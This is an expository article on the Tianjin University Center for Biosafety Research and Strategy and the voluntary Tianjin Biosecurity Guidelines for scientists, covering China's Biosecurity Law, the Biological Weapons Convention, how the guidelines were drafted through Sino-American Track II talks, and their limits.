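# The Tianjin University Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy and the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines

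## The Center and the problem it works on

The Tianjin University Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy (the Center) is a policy institute in Tianjin, a port city in northern China. Its staff study how biology can cause harm, through laboratory accidents or deliberate misuse, and advise Chinese ministries and international bodies on how to prevent it. Its director is Zhang Weiwen, a synthetic biologist. Outside China, the Center is known mostly for the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists (the Guidelines), a set of ten voluntary principles against the misuse of biology. The Center finished the Guidelines in July 2021 with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American research institute, and the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a worldwide network of more than 140 academies of science, medicine and engineering.

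The Guidelines began as a model code that the Center's scholars drafted and that China and Pakistan submitted to the members of the Biological Weapons Convention in 2016, according to the IAP's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*. Chinese and American experts then revised the draft together. When a Chinese diplomat presented the result in Geneva in 2021, the two governments were at odds over biosecurity, especially the origins of Covid-19, Amber Wang reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Outsiders are interested in the Center in large part because experts from both countries could agree on a text despite this dispute. The Center has since also joined talks on the biological risks of AI.

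### Accidents, theft and research that cuts both ways

Biosafety measures prevent accidental exposure to biological agents or their accidental release. For example, a technician might handle a salmonella culture inside a ventilated cabinet to avoid inhaling it or contaminating her food. Biosecurity measures prevent the theft, misuse or deliberate release of biological agents, data, equipment or skills, for example by locking the laboratory freezer and keeping a list of who holds the key.

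Biosafety and biosecurity overlap in practice. Wang Qian (2007), in *Efforts to Strengthen Biosafety and Biosecurity in China*, noted that laboratory safety rules may also contain rules against unauthorised access, and that neglecting either can undermine the other. Wang worked on arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry but wrote in a personal capacity. Her main example of failure was a 2004 accident in which two researchers at a Chinese disease-control institute caught SARS, the respiratory disease that had caused an epidemic the year before. They and their colleagues had worked on specimens in an ordinary laboratory without the proper equipment. Barr (2009), in *The Importance of China as a Biosecurity Actor*, put the final toll at eight infections and one death, and traced the outbreak to a batch of virus that staff wrongly believed they had inactivated, an error that tighter access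 controls would not have prevented.

Dual-use research is research done for peaceful ends whose results could also be used to cause harm. Suppose a chemist finds a cheaper way to join short pieces of DNA into a whole gene. The method helps a drug company make an enzyme faster, but it also saves some work for someone who wants to build a pathogen. Biosafety cabinets and locks do little about this risk because it lies in the knowledge itself. The scientists who do the work are often best placed to notice the risk, which is the basic case for a code of conduct.

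Barr interviewed scientists and officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou and found that laboratory safety was improving but few people knew much about dual-use research. Infectious disease was the threat they had lived through. One scientist told him, half in jest, that America had many enemies and China had none. A microbiologist at Fudan University in Shanghai complained that laboratories lacked "software", meaning that the country was buying cabinets and locks faster than it was training people to use them. Barr also read a 141-page booklet given to Beijing hospital laboratories shortly before the 2008 Olympics and found nothing in it on deliberate misuse. His interviews were informal and are now old. But in a 2023 talk, *Developing Biosecurity Education for Life Science Researchers*, Xue Yang, one of the Center's legal scholars, still gave scientists' lack of awareness as a reason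 to teach biosecurity.

### One Chinese term for both

The usual Chinese term for both biosafety and biosecurity is *shengwu anquan*. *Shengwu* means "biological", and *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so the phrase does not distinguish preventing accidents from preventing theft. Wang wrote in 2007 that a separate word for biosecurity, *shengwu anbao*, had only recently come into the language. It caught on slowly. Many of the people Barr interviewed had never encountered it, and those who used it often meant laboratory safety.

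The Center's Chinese name, which appears in the byline of Xue (2024), contains the older and wider term. The university translates this term as "Biosafety", but a lecture announcement from UESTC, a university in Chengdu, uses "Biosecurity Strategy Research Center" (*Notice for First Anniversary Celebration Series of AI-HSS*, 2025). The English name is therefore a poor guide to the Center's remit, which has always included deliberate misuse.

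The same thing happens with China's main statute in the field, which Haynes (2021) transliterates as *Shengwu anquan fa* in *China's New Biosecurity Law Gives Limited Insight into Government Priorities*. Most English texts call it the Biosecurity Law, but *Advances in Synthetic Biology and Biosafety Governance* has "Biosafety Law". The legislature adopted the law in October 2020, effective 15 April 2021, and amended it in April 2024, according to NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology* connects the law with the Covid-19 pandemic and notes that lawmakers passed it only a year after its introduction.

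Under this law *shengwu anquan* stretches well past both English words. Article 2, in the National People's Congress' *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2024)* (2024), defines it as a condition of the whole country: the state can prevent and respond to biological threats, people and ecosystems are relatively free from danger, and biotechnology develops in a stable way. The law then applies to

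- epidemics among people, animals and plants
- biotechnology research and its applications
- laboratories that handle pathogens
- human genetic material and other biological resources
- invasive species and biodiversity
- microbes' resistance to drugs
- bioterrorism and biological weapons
- any other activity related to biosecurity.

A March 2026 report from the Asia Centre for Health Security traces how the idea grew. Before the SARS outbreak of 2003, Chinese policy dealt mainly with infectious disease, quarantine and the protection of farming. SARS turned it into a question of how the state organises itself. In 2014 President Xi Jinping's doctrine of "holistic" national security made biological risk a part of national security, and the law of 2020 wrote that into statute. The report describes international organisations' definitions as narrower than China's. This is fair for the World Health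 Organization, whose definition concerns the loss, theft and misuse of microbes and toxins, but less so for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which also counts food safety, invasive species and genetically modified organisms as biosecurity. The Chinese definition is more unusual in tying biosecurity to state security and in counting a thriving biotechnology industry as part of it.

The law directly affects scientists at Chinese universities. Article 7 requires research institutions to teach biosecurity law and ethics to students and staff. Article 61, in the English text that China Daily published as *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), prohibits anyone from developing, making, holding or using biological weapons. Under Article 87, the Central Military Commission regulates the armed forces' biosecurity work separately.

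### The treaty on biological weapons

Article 61 also carries out an obligation China has under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which has been in force since 26 March 1975. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, counts 189 member states in its overview, *Biological Weapons Convention*. Members agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, to destroy any they have, and not to help anyone else get them. Each must also take the national measures needed to enforce the ban on its own territory. In August 2024, the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* listed six states, including Israel, that had neither signed nor ratified the treaty.

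The treaty has no list of banned agents, and instead prohibits any biological agent or toxin whose type and quantity are not justified by prevention, protection or another peaceful use. The Chinese law defines biological weapons in almost the same words. A laboratory may therefore keep a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine, but an inspector who found the vial would have to judge what it was for, so dual-use research is a problem in applying the treaty as well as for individual scientists.

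The BWC has no inspectors, unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, which has an organisation that checks what its members do. On 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded BWC members that they have no way to verify one another's compliance and no permanent body to assess new science, The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). A state that suspects another of cheating can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States each hold a veto there.

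China joined the treaty in 1984 and has often reminded the other members that it was a victim of biological weapons. During the Sino-Japanese War, a Japanese army unit spread plague, anthrax, cholera and typhoid in China, and Barr cites estimates of hundreds of thousands of deaths. Barr also reports that American intelligence believed China had kept up an offensive biological weapons programme. China has consistently denied ever having had one. Nobody has confirmed the American suspicion, and the treaty gives China no way to clear itself.

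Members can add to the treaty's working rules at a Review Conference, which normally takes place every five years in Geneva. In 1986, for example, they agreed on confidence-building measures meant to reduce suspicion about one another's biological work, according to UNODA's archive. Review Conferences decide by consensus, so one member can block a proposal that all the others support, whether it is for a modest declaration or a system of inspections. A working group has spent four years preparing proposals for the next conference, in 2027, and verification is one of its seven topics. By September 2026 it had five negotiating days left and several unresolved disputes, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

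A voluntary code for scientists looks attractive in these conditions because it needs no inspectors and binds no government. The Review Conference can still endorse it only if every member agrees.

### The Center and its director

Tianjin University founded the Center in September 2016, according to both the Center's notice, *Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy of Tianjin University Joined Tianjin Think Tanks* (2018), and China Daily's *TJU's commitment to Biosafety* (2018). The notice describes the Center's purpose as carrying out President Xi's security doctrine and dealing with bioterrorism, large epidemics and the misuse of biotechnology. In November 2016 the Center's experts attended the BWC's Eighth Review Conference with the foreign ministry. There the head of the Chinese delegation, Fu Cong, spoke of the government's long-term cooperation with the Center. The Center was about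 two months old, so he presumably meant earlier work with the same people, or a plan. In December the Ministry of Education's science committee made the Center a "strategic research base", and in its announcement (2016) the Center promised scientific advice for national biosafety policy.

At the BWC, however, the Center is a non-governmental organisation. Tianjin University reported that the Center applied for registration in November 2017 with the foreign ministry's support and was approved in time for that December's meeting in Geneva. It was one of 12 such organisations there and made its own statement on 5 December. The university calls it China's first think tank on biosafety strategy, and the Center describes itself as the first non-governmental organisation in Asia to register with the BWC. Both have an interest in making these claims. The Center speaks in its own name and not as part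 of the Chinese delegation, but it still has links to the state. It belongs to a public university, holds a ministry's accreditation and says it keeps close ties with the ministries of science and foreign affairs.

Zhang came to the subject as a biologist who studies photosynthetic microorganisms. According to UESTC's announcement, he has published more than 280 papers. He holds a chair at Tianjin University and is deputy director of a national laboratory for synthetic biology, which is the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms, usually by writing and assembling DNA. He is also chief scientist of the national research programme in the field for 2020–2025 and again for 2025–2029. He sits on the biosafety committee of iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology, and on the board of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science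 (IBBIS). He is the only Chinese member of an expert group under the UN's biodiversity convention.

This gives him a standing with biologists that a lawyer or a diplomat would not have. It also gives him a stake in the field's growth, since he helps lead the national programme whose risks he warns about. Several of his colleagues are in the same position. The Center's home page reports grants to its staff for synthetic biology research. Others come from law, computer science and sociology. One of the lawyers, Leifan Wang, helped draft the Guidelines, according to her WHO biography. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in the Era of Synthetic Biology* (Rivers, Cicero and colleagues, 2019) lists Jie Song as head of the office among the staff behind a joint workshop with Johns Hopkins.

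### Four lines of work

In the webinar slides *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology*, Zhang (2025) divides the Center's work into domestic policy and law, technical solutions, global policy, and education.

The clearest example of the Center's domestic policy work is a report by Sun Youhai and Xue Yang on the threat that new dual-use biotechnology poses to China. The Ministry of Education printed it in a briefing series for think tanks. Liu Yandong, then a vice premier, approved it and sent it to the relevant departments, and it later won a first prize for policy advice. The Center's notice ends there, so it is hard to tell whether the report changed any rule. The Center's lawyers have also written about the Biosecurity Law since it took effect. *Towards Better Governance on Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Xue and Shang, 2022) reviews the law's chapter on biotechnology, which requires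 research institutions to classify their work by risk and to get some of it approved or put on file.

The technical work includes a survey, finished in March 2025, of how Chinese makers of synthetic DNA check their orders.

Apart from the Guidelines, the Center's global work includes rules for animal laboratories. From 27 to 29 November 2018, Zhang was in Paris as one of six experts invited by the World Organisation for Animal Health to draft guidance on dual-use research for its 182 members. The draft covered how veterinary laboratories should identify, assess and manage such research. Li and Jin report in *TJU Professor Zhang Weiwen Participates in Making UN International Science and Technology Policy* that Zhang was the only participant from a developing country and that his comments on risk assessment and the duties of academic institutions went into the draft. Their article is the university's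 own account, and it wrongly treats the organisation, a separate intergovernmental body, as part of the United Nations.

The Center reaches the most people through education. Xue reported that by December 2023 it had offered two courses, one on biosafety and professional ethics and one on biosafety and biosecurity legislation, to 1,200 students. Xue called them the first of their kind at a Chinese technical university. The ethics course drew students from automation, architecture, pharmacy and law as well as the life sciences. This mix makes some sense, because engineers may also misjudge dual-use research. Staff have also taught in international programmes, including a 2022 training course for more than 60 young officials, health workers and medical students from Asia and Africa. Xue gave enrolment figures but no measure of whether the teaching changed how anyone worked.

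## What the ten guidelines ask, and what a voluntary code can do

China and Pakistan submitted the official English text of the Guidelines to BWC members in August 2021 as an annex to a working paper, *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2021). The text has a preamble, ten brief paragraphs, one footnote and a closing paragraph on scope. The preamble encourages scientists, research institutions and governments to include "elements" of the text in their own rules, so nobody has to adopt all ten guidelines. Most of the paragraphs describe what people "should" do, and the text never uses the word "must".

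The footnote defines "scientists" very broadly, as anyone whose work includes biological science. It explicitly includes funders, teachers, project planners, managers, and people who disseminate results or oversee research, in companies as well as universities. A grant officer who approves a virology project therefore has the same duty to think about misuse as the virologist. The definition does not mention AI developers. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, sent the General Assembly a copy of the guidelines with his *Letter dated 23 September 2021*, but that copy has no footnote. Someone who reads only that version will probably take "scientists" in the ordinary sense.

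The Guidelines deal with deliberate misuse, in line with the BWC. The closing paragraph describes preventing accidents as equally important and closely intertwined with preventing misuse, but doesn't discuss it further. In practice, the Guidelines don't separate the two strictly. Guideline 5 calls for a culture of safety as well as security, and guideline 4 protects the people and animals in experiments, which has little to do with weapons. The distinction is even less clear in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's Chinese version, *科学家生物安全行为准则天津指南*, because its title and guideline 5 both use *shengwu anquan*, which covers both safety and security.

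### Who should do what

Most of the text concerns the individual scientist. Under guideline 1, scientists should respect human life and social ethics, use biology for peaceful purposes, and guard against malicious uses, including harm to the environment. Under guideline 2, they should know and obey the national and international rules on biological research, including the ban on biological weapons. The guideline also encourages scientists and their professional bodies to help improve legislation. Under guideline 3, scientists should conduct research with integrity and be aware that biology can be used for weapons. It also calls for measures against the misuse of products, data, expertise and equipment, but does not specify who should take them. Under guideline 4, scientists should protect the welfare of human and non-human research participants.

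Scientists share their other duties with organisations. They should look for risks at every stage of a project (guideline 5). With their professional associations, they should keep the scientific community well trained and take regular ethics training themselves, and the people who design the training should consult social scientists and humanities scholars (guideline 6). With scientific organisations, they should explain biology and its risks to the public and correct misunderstandings (guideline 8). Guideline 10 encourages scientists and institutions to work with colleagues abroad, share good practice and offer expertise when a biological threat arises.

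Guideline 9 covers institutions, including funders and regulators. They should ensure that nobody uses their expertise, equipment or facilities for harmful ends at any stage of the work. They should also set up a system for training scientists and procedures to monitor, assess and reduce risks in both research and publication. Under guideline 5, institutions and scientists share responsibility for creating oversight mechanisms and working rules. The guidelines mention governments by name only in the preamble, so a ministry has specific duties only if it funds, regulates or carries out research.

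Journals appear only in guideline 7. Under that guideline, journals and the scientists who write for them should weigh the benefits of publishing a result against the harm it could do.

### What kind of code this is

Xue (2024) distinguishes three kinds of code in *全球生物安全治理中的科学家行为准则探究*, an article on scientists' codes of conduct and global biosecurity. An aspirational code states ideals in general terms and relies on the individual's conscience. An advisory code adds specific guidance on living up to those ideals. An enforceable code defines acceptable conduct, is usually linked to national law, and in effect depends on the power of the state. Xue calls the Guidelines aspirational because they consist mainly of declarations about the convictions scientists should hold.

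Others at the Center describe the guidelines differently. Wang, Song and Zhang (2021) wrote in *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists* that they contain "actionable recommendations" for institutions and governments. An institution can hold regular ethics training and set up a monitoring procedure, but the guidelines do not specify how often the training should take place or what the procedure should contain, so Xue's label seems more accurate.

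Chemists had a similar text six years earlier. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty on chemical weapons, developed the Hague Ethical Guidelines with outside experts in 2015. The Hague guidelines were one of three models for the Tianjin text, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Developing Ethical Standards for Life Science Researchers* (2023). The others were the earlier draft from China and Pakistan and the IAP's 2005 statement on biosecurity.

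The Tianjin guidelines borrow wording from the Hague guidelines. The OPCW's leaflet *The Hague Ethical Guidelines* (2025) says chemists should be aware of "the multiple uses of chemicals", including their use as weapons. Tianjin guideline 3 refers to "the multiple applications of biological sciences" and then mentions biological weapons. Guideline 8 uses nearly the same phrase as the Hague text's call to prevent the misuse of scientific knowledge, tools and technologies. Both texts also serve as a basis for other codes. A footnote in the original edition of the OPCW's *The Hague Ethical Guidelines* uses "code" for everything from the Hippocratic Oath to rules in a chemist's terms of employment. An employer could likewise make a Tianjin guideline enforceable by writing it into terms of employment, without waiting for a legislature.

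The bigger difference is who promotes each text. The OPCW has a permanent staff and a director-general, who announced the Hague text to the organisation's Executive Council in October 2015 and urged member states to pass it on to ministries and universities, according to the OPCW's *Hague Ethical Guidelines 2nd Workshop Report*. The OPCW reported that the text later served as a basis for a Global Chemists' Code of Ethics. In 2022 a trade association that speaks for more than 1,300 chemical distributors endorsed the Hague text, according to the OPCW's *International Chemical Trade Association Endorses Hague Ethical Guidelines* (2022). The BWC has no comparable organisation to do this work. Even in chemistry, these are signs that organisations took up the text, but they don't show that chemists behave differently.

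Biologists had codes of conduct before 2021. Wang and colleagues list examples from the Netherlands, Japan, Malaysia, Australia and the American Society for Microbiology. Xue complains that earlier codes multiplied after 2000 but stayed regional or confined to particular fields. The Guidelines give these codes a common reference and are wide in scope, with paragraphs on public engagement and international cooperation.

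Some of the older texts were more practical. Malaysia's 2015 draft code also had ten elements, which included reporting misuse and supplying, shipping and transporting materials, according to *Is Malaysia Ready for Human Gene Editing*. The Dutch code also covered transport. The Guidelines are about deliberate misuse, yet they have no paragraph on transport and no advice for a scientist who suspects a colleague of misusing the laboratory.

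### A worrying result and a missing committee

Suppose a group working on a vaccine for a livestock disease accidentally discovers a change that lets the virus evade the vaccine, and wants to publish the finding.

Guideline 7 partly answers the question. The authors and the journal share the duty to consider misuse, so the authors should do so before they submit the paper. The text does not favour withholding the result. It calls for wide communication of the benefits of research, and vaccine makers need to know that their product can fail. Under guideline 5, the group should also have considered possible misuse when it planned the experiment.

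The text does not specify how to balance benefit and harm. The group could publish everything, publish the finding without the method, or tell only the manufacturers and the veterinary authorities, and it could defend any of these choices as balanced. If the editor wants to cut the method and the authors refuse, nobody has the authority to make the final decision. If the authors post the paper on a preprint server instead, it is unclear whether the server counts as a journal, although the people who run it may count as "scientists" under the footnote.

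Xue's paraphrase of guideline 7 calls for limits or a ban on spreading results that non-state actors could abuse to threaten public health. This is much stricter than the official text, which contains no such ban. If a researcher at the Center can read guideline 7 this way, two careful laboratories could easily reach opposite decisions, each believing that it had followed the Guidelines.

The guidelines are clearer about an institute with forty biologists and nobody who reviews projects for possible misuse. Guidelines 5 and 9 both call for oversight, so the institute does not meet them, and a worried postdoc could show the two paragraphs to the director.

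The director would still have to decide almost everything. The Guidelines do not require a committee, so an institute could appoint one part-time officer, or ask project leaders to fill in a form, and plausibly claim to have an "appropriate" mechanism. They also do not specify which projects need review, whether the reviewer can stop a project, or whether project leaders may review their own work. Guideline 5 gives the task to scientists and institutions together, which makes it easy for each to wait for the other. To fill the gap, Xue sensibly recommends internal biosafety and ethics committees that assess risks throughout a project, but this advice is not part of the ten guidelines.

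### Rewriting guideline 2 for China

The Guidelines leave such details to local codes, and Xue gives an example of how to write one. Guideline 2 says that scientists should know and observe the applicable laws, international instruments and norms. A biologist in Tianjin who wants to comply must first work out which ones apply. Xue replaces the general phrase with a list:

- the Declaration of Helsinki, an international statement of ethics for medical research on people
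- the Biosecurity Law
- China's ethical principles for research on human embryonic stem cells
- the Drug Administration Law
- the regulation on the clinical use of new biomedical technologies
- the measures on safety in biotechnology research and development.

A teacher can set an exam on this list, and a laboratory head can check whether new staff have read the documents. In Xue's terms, the rule has moved from aspirational to advisory. It is also partly enforceable, because several of the documents are binding and carry their own penalties.

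The example also shows what can go wrong when an institute turns the guidelines into its own code. Four of the six documents mainly concern patients, research subjects or medicines. The BWC is missing, even though guideline 2 specifically mentions the prohibition of biological weapons. Xue offers the list only as an illustration, and the Biosecurity Law does contain China's own ban on such weapons. Still, an institute that copied the list unchanged would have a code that covered medical ethics better than deliberate misuse. The list will also go out of date as the law changes, which is one reason Xue wants national academies and scientific societies to revise their codes regularly.

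### The case against a code without sanctions

Scientists face no penalty for ignoring the Guidelines unless an employer or funder has written them into its own terms. People who want to cause harm are the least likely to follow a voluntary code, so the Guidelines can at best influence well-meaning scientists, and the sceptic doubts that they influence even them.

A small case from community biology supports scepticism about voluntary codes. During the Covid-19 pandemic, JOGL, an online community for do-it-yourself science, had a board that wrote biosafety guidelines for its projects. *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science* reports that the guidelines helped JOGL turn some projects away. But board members and leaders doubted that participants knew about the guidelines, and one board member could hardly find them. Nobody followed up on whether projects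 complied.

Professional scientists may have a different problem. *Unmet Expectations* (Greene, Relman and Palmer, 2025) analysed 127 responses to an early 2022 survey of life scientists at a leading American research university. Most participants answered questions about only one type of risk, which kept the survey short. Of those asked about the deliberate misuse of biological agents, 82% agreed at least slightly that they had an unofficial responsibility to consider it in their own work. But only 2 of 31 considered it as often as they thought a typical colleague should. Of all participants, 13% reported any training on deliberate misuse, compared with 70% for laboratory accidents.

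These are small groups at one university, and most participants worked with fairly low-risk organisms. The survey did not ask about the Guidelines. But if the pattern holds more widely, telling scientists they are responsible adds little, because most already agree. They lack training and a regular occasion to think about misuse. Most participants said their laboratory meetings never or almost never covered it. On this evidence, the guidelines on training and institutional oversight could achieve more than the ones on ethics and awareness.

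Defenders of codes reply that law alone is not enough. Xue argues that legislation is costly and slow while biotechnology moves quickly. Codes can fill the gap, and some of their prohibitions can later become law. Xue also concedes that codes often have little effect because nobody applies them strictly. Writing a code may itself help. After a 2012 dispute over experiments with H5N1 bird flu, the Swiss Academy of Sciences' Forum for Genetic Research invited life scientists to a series of discussions as it developed a code. According to *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, the forum expected the process to make them more alert to biosecurity.

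The best-known precedent for self-regulation is the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where scientists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The US National Institutes of Health then issued guidelines that prohibited some experiments. *Pathogen Security* credits scientists with avoiding restrictive legislation by acting early. This precedent only partly fits Xue's argument, because the guidelines took the place of legislation instead of preparing the way for it. They were also tied to funding, since they applied to all recombinant DNA work at any institution that received federal funds for it. The Tianjin guidelines have no such tie, but a funder could create one by making the oversight in guideline 9 a condition of its grants.

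### Teaching and adoption so far

Between December 2021 and April 2022, Lijun Shang, Malcolm Dando and colleagues at London Metropolitan University surveyed people who had run biosecurity education projects. They wanted to know what experience and materials a country could draw on if it decided to implement the Guidelines. From the literature, they estimated that there had been at most about 100 such projects since the turn of the century. Their questionnaire had 13 closed and 8 open questions. They hoped for 25 replies and received 26, and published the results in *Biosafety and Health* in 2022.

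Shang and Dando acknowledge in *Biosecurity Education in Support of the Tianjin Guidelines* that the sample was not random. It missed known projects in Ukraine, the Middle East and North Africa, and West Africa, and some respondents skipped questions. Most organisers were academic life scientists, and they had worked in many countries, so people around the world know how to set up this kind of teaching. The projects usually used English, and very few translated their materials even into the UN's other official languages. Few involved ethics experts from the humanities, which is a problem for a code that puts so much weight on ethics. Lectures and seminars were common, but online courses and on-the-job training were less so. To reach more scientists, the team suggested free cartoons, manga and films.

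*Are there sufficient education resources to underpin effective implementation* (Shang and Dando, 2022) reports a more basic weakness: organisers had rarely evaluated their methods adequately or repeated them elsewhere. Even a country that wanted to copy the best course would have trouble identifying it.

The survey measured what teaching was available, not how widely the Guidelines had been adopted. The projects went back two decades, so most must have ended before the Guidelines existed. Shang was also close to the subject, having written *Building and implementing a multi-level system of ethical code for biologists* (2021) with Xue and Zhang Weiwen. But the team did not overstate what codes can do. London Metropolitan University's *"Major improvement" needed in biosecurity education of life scientists* (2022) quotes it as writing that without education, "attitudes and awareness will remain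 largely unchanged".

Some of the missing material has since appeared. *Addressing the biological security educational gap* (Shang, Dando and Zhang, 2024) describes a 20-chapter textbook that the three edited, *Essentials of Biological Security*. Xue wrote its chapter on the Hague and Tianjin texts, and the editors plan further volumes on elements of the Guidelines. Shang's centre also won a charitable grant to help build an International Biological Security Education Network. The network reported on its first year in a newsletter (IBSEN, 2025).

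Adoption by institutions is harder to document. The clearest case up to 2026 is Tianjin University, where the Center bases its biosafety teaching on the Guidelines, as Xue reported in 2023. It is difficult to find another university, a funder or a journal that has publicly rewritten its rules to match them.

No study appears to have measured whether the Guidelines change what scientists do. Such a study would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could put the questions from Greene and colleagues to an institute's staff before the institute adopts a local code and again a year later, and compare the answers with those from a similar institute without a code.

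## How unofficial talks produced the Guidelines, and what governments did with them

The Guidelines came out of a Track II dialogue, in which experts from different countries meet without formally representing their governments. Unlike official delegates, these experts do not speak under instructions and cannot commit a state, so they are freer to suggest ideas, admit weaknesses in their own countries or keep meeting while their governments quarrel. But their agreements lead to nothing unless someone with authority acts on them. When officials join the experts, diplomats call the talks Track 1.5.

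### From a Chinese model code to Washington

Codes of conduct were a familiar subject in Geneva long before the Center existed. By Xue's count, they were a main topic at BWC meetings more than five times between 2002 and 2012, and member states submitted nearly 40 working papers on them. The subject then lost its separate place on the agenda. In December 2015 China tried to revive it by proposing a model code for biologists, which Pakistan co-sponsored.

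The Center opened nine months later, and its scholars wrote the draft that China and Pakistan took to the Eighth Review Conference in November 2016. Xue credits the draft with getting members to agree to encourage voluntary codes and to put the development of a code for biologists on their work programme for 2017–2020. In 2018 the Chinese government, Tianjin University and the BWC's small secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, held an international seminar on the code in Tianjin. China and Pakistan submitted a revised draft that August.

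The Americans became involved by a different route, a one-day meeting on synthetic biology that the Center and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held at a Washington hotel on 26 July 2019. More than 100 people attended, and Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, sponsored the project. In their meeting report, Rivers and colleagues mention the model code as an example of existing work but record no drafting.

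Sun Youhai, dean of Tianjin University's law school, said that Chinese regulation needed improvement, especially in enforcement, and that the 2018 work in China to alter two human embryos had subverted the rules. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, thought some projects were too risky to do at all and wanted governments to consider which ones. Tom Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins center, asked whether states have any right to know when another state is doing work that could set off the uncontrolled spread of a lethal pathogen, but Rivers and colleagues record no answer.

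Government officials also spoke at the meeting. Lyu Xiaodong, a deputy director in the Chinese foreign ministry's disarmament department, called international collaboration unsatisfactory. Christopher Park of the US State Department argued that frameworks like the BWC were insufficient for the new risks and that no single body oversaw the governance of dual-use technology. Other speakers came from the US health department and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. All of them appeared under their official titles, so the meeting was closer to Track 1.5 than to a private conversation between scholars.

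Rivers and colleagues stress how much the two sides had in common. Tianjin University's article *Chinese Experts Offer Solution to Synthetic Biology Security Challenges* has a more national tone. In it, Zhang Weiwen urges China to assemble experts in diplomacy, military affairs, technology and law who can join international rule-making and offer "Chinese wisdom". The Center evidently wanted the dialogue to bring both a shared approach to risk and a larger Chinese voice.

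### The joint text of 2021

Work on the text picked up in January 2021, with the IAP as a third partner. The three organisations wrote the first drafts themselves. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, they presented a draft on 8 April to an online meeting of 21 scientists and governance experts from 15 countries, who also sent written comments and met again on 26 May to agree on the text. Peter McGrath, the IAP's coordinator, drafted and edited parts of it. Xue counts more than 30 rounds of consultation in all and says the IAP helped balance Chinese and American ideas about governance.

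Tianjin University reported that Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, later spoke of scientists from more than 20 countries. That number may include people the organisers consulted outside the workshops. The figure of 15 is safer to cite because it refers to a particular meeting.

China and Pakistan's 2016 draft was a "Model Code of Conduct for Biological Scientists", which an institution could in principle adopt as it stood. The biggest change in the 2021 text is that it offers guidelines for people writing or revising their own codes of conduct. The InterAcademy Partnership expects research institutions as well as individual scientists to follow it, so its audience is wider than the old title suggests.

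The joint editing may also have softened the code. Xue's paraphrase includes the ban on spreading dangerous results that is missing from the official guideline 7. It also includes a call for the academic community to condemn misconduct publicly, which is missing from the official text too. Both could be left over from the Chinese drafts, although Xue does not say so.

### How unofficial were the talks?

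Xue is open about the Chinese government's role. In Xue's account, Beijing had noticed how much Western think tanks influenced biosecurity policy and wanted an internationally active one of its own. It helped the Center register at the BWC, gave it the early model code to draft, and guided it to set up a Track II dialogue with Johns Hopkins, which Xue describes as having considerable influence on American biosecurity decisions. Xue adds that China avoided having state bodies write the code so as not to overplay the role of governments, so the non-governmental form was partly a matter of presentation.

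Xue works at the Center and argues throughout the article that the Guidelines are a Chinese gift to the world, so Xue has a reason to overstate the state's role. But the IAP also reports that the partners worked "in close liaison" with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry. It does not explain the phrase, which could cover anything from an occasional briefing to comments on drafts. Both governments clearly knew about the work, but there is evidence that the Chinese government set up the dialogue and none that the US government did.

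Such ties can make a dialogue more useful. Any one member can block a decision at the BWC, so a text that surprises either foreign ministry has little chance of approval there. Officials who follow the drafting can point out unacceptable wording while it is still easy to change, then take the result to meetings where professors have no vote. The contacts may well have helped in this case. Richard Guthrie, who reports on BWC meetings, recalled in CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) that the United States argued in 2022 for endorsing a text that had begun as a Chinese proposal.

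Participants in such talks cannot be sure whose views they are hearing. A scholar whose institute depends on a ministry's goodwill may be thinking aloud or repeating the ministry's line, and the words could be the same. Close ties to government may also keep awkward subjects out of the talks. The Guidelines do not cover verification, how to handle accusations of cheating, or Inglesby's question about a right to know. These subjects may not belong in a code for scientists, and there is no evidence that officials kept them out. But a text that required more of the two governments would have been a better test of the experts' independence.

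A government that helps produce a text may also want to claim it as its own. Xue presents the Guidelines as the first international biosecurity initiative with a Chinese place name and mainly Chinese content. That description is good publicity in China, but it makes it easier for another government to treat the Guidelines as belonging to China.

The ties probably helped on balance, since the Guidelines needed both ministries to tolerate them and required little of either. But the ties also make the agreement weaker evidence of what Chinese and American scientists would have written on their own.

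### Who has endorsed the text

The IAP endorsed the Guidelines in July 2021, after members of its Statements Governance Committee reviewed the text and its steering committee approved it. The endorsement commits the network as an organisation, but it does not mean that each member academy examined the ten guidelines. According to Tianjin University, however, McGrath said in 2022 that more than 150 national institutions supported them. There is firmer evidence of individual academies' support for the IAP's older statement on biosecurity, which more than 60 national academies endorsed.

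China began the diplomatic campaign the following month. Li Song introduced the text at a BWC meeting of experts on 2 September 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines*. Later that month, China's ambassador in New York had his letter and the Guidelines circulated to the UN General Assembly. Xue calls this a formal submission, which is accurate but makes it sound more significant than it was. A member state can ask the UN to circulate a letter without a vote, so circulation does not show what other members think of the contents.

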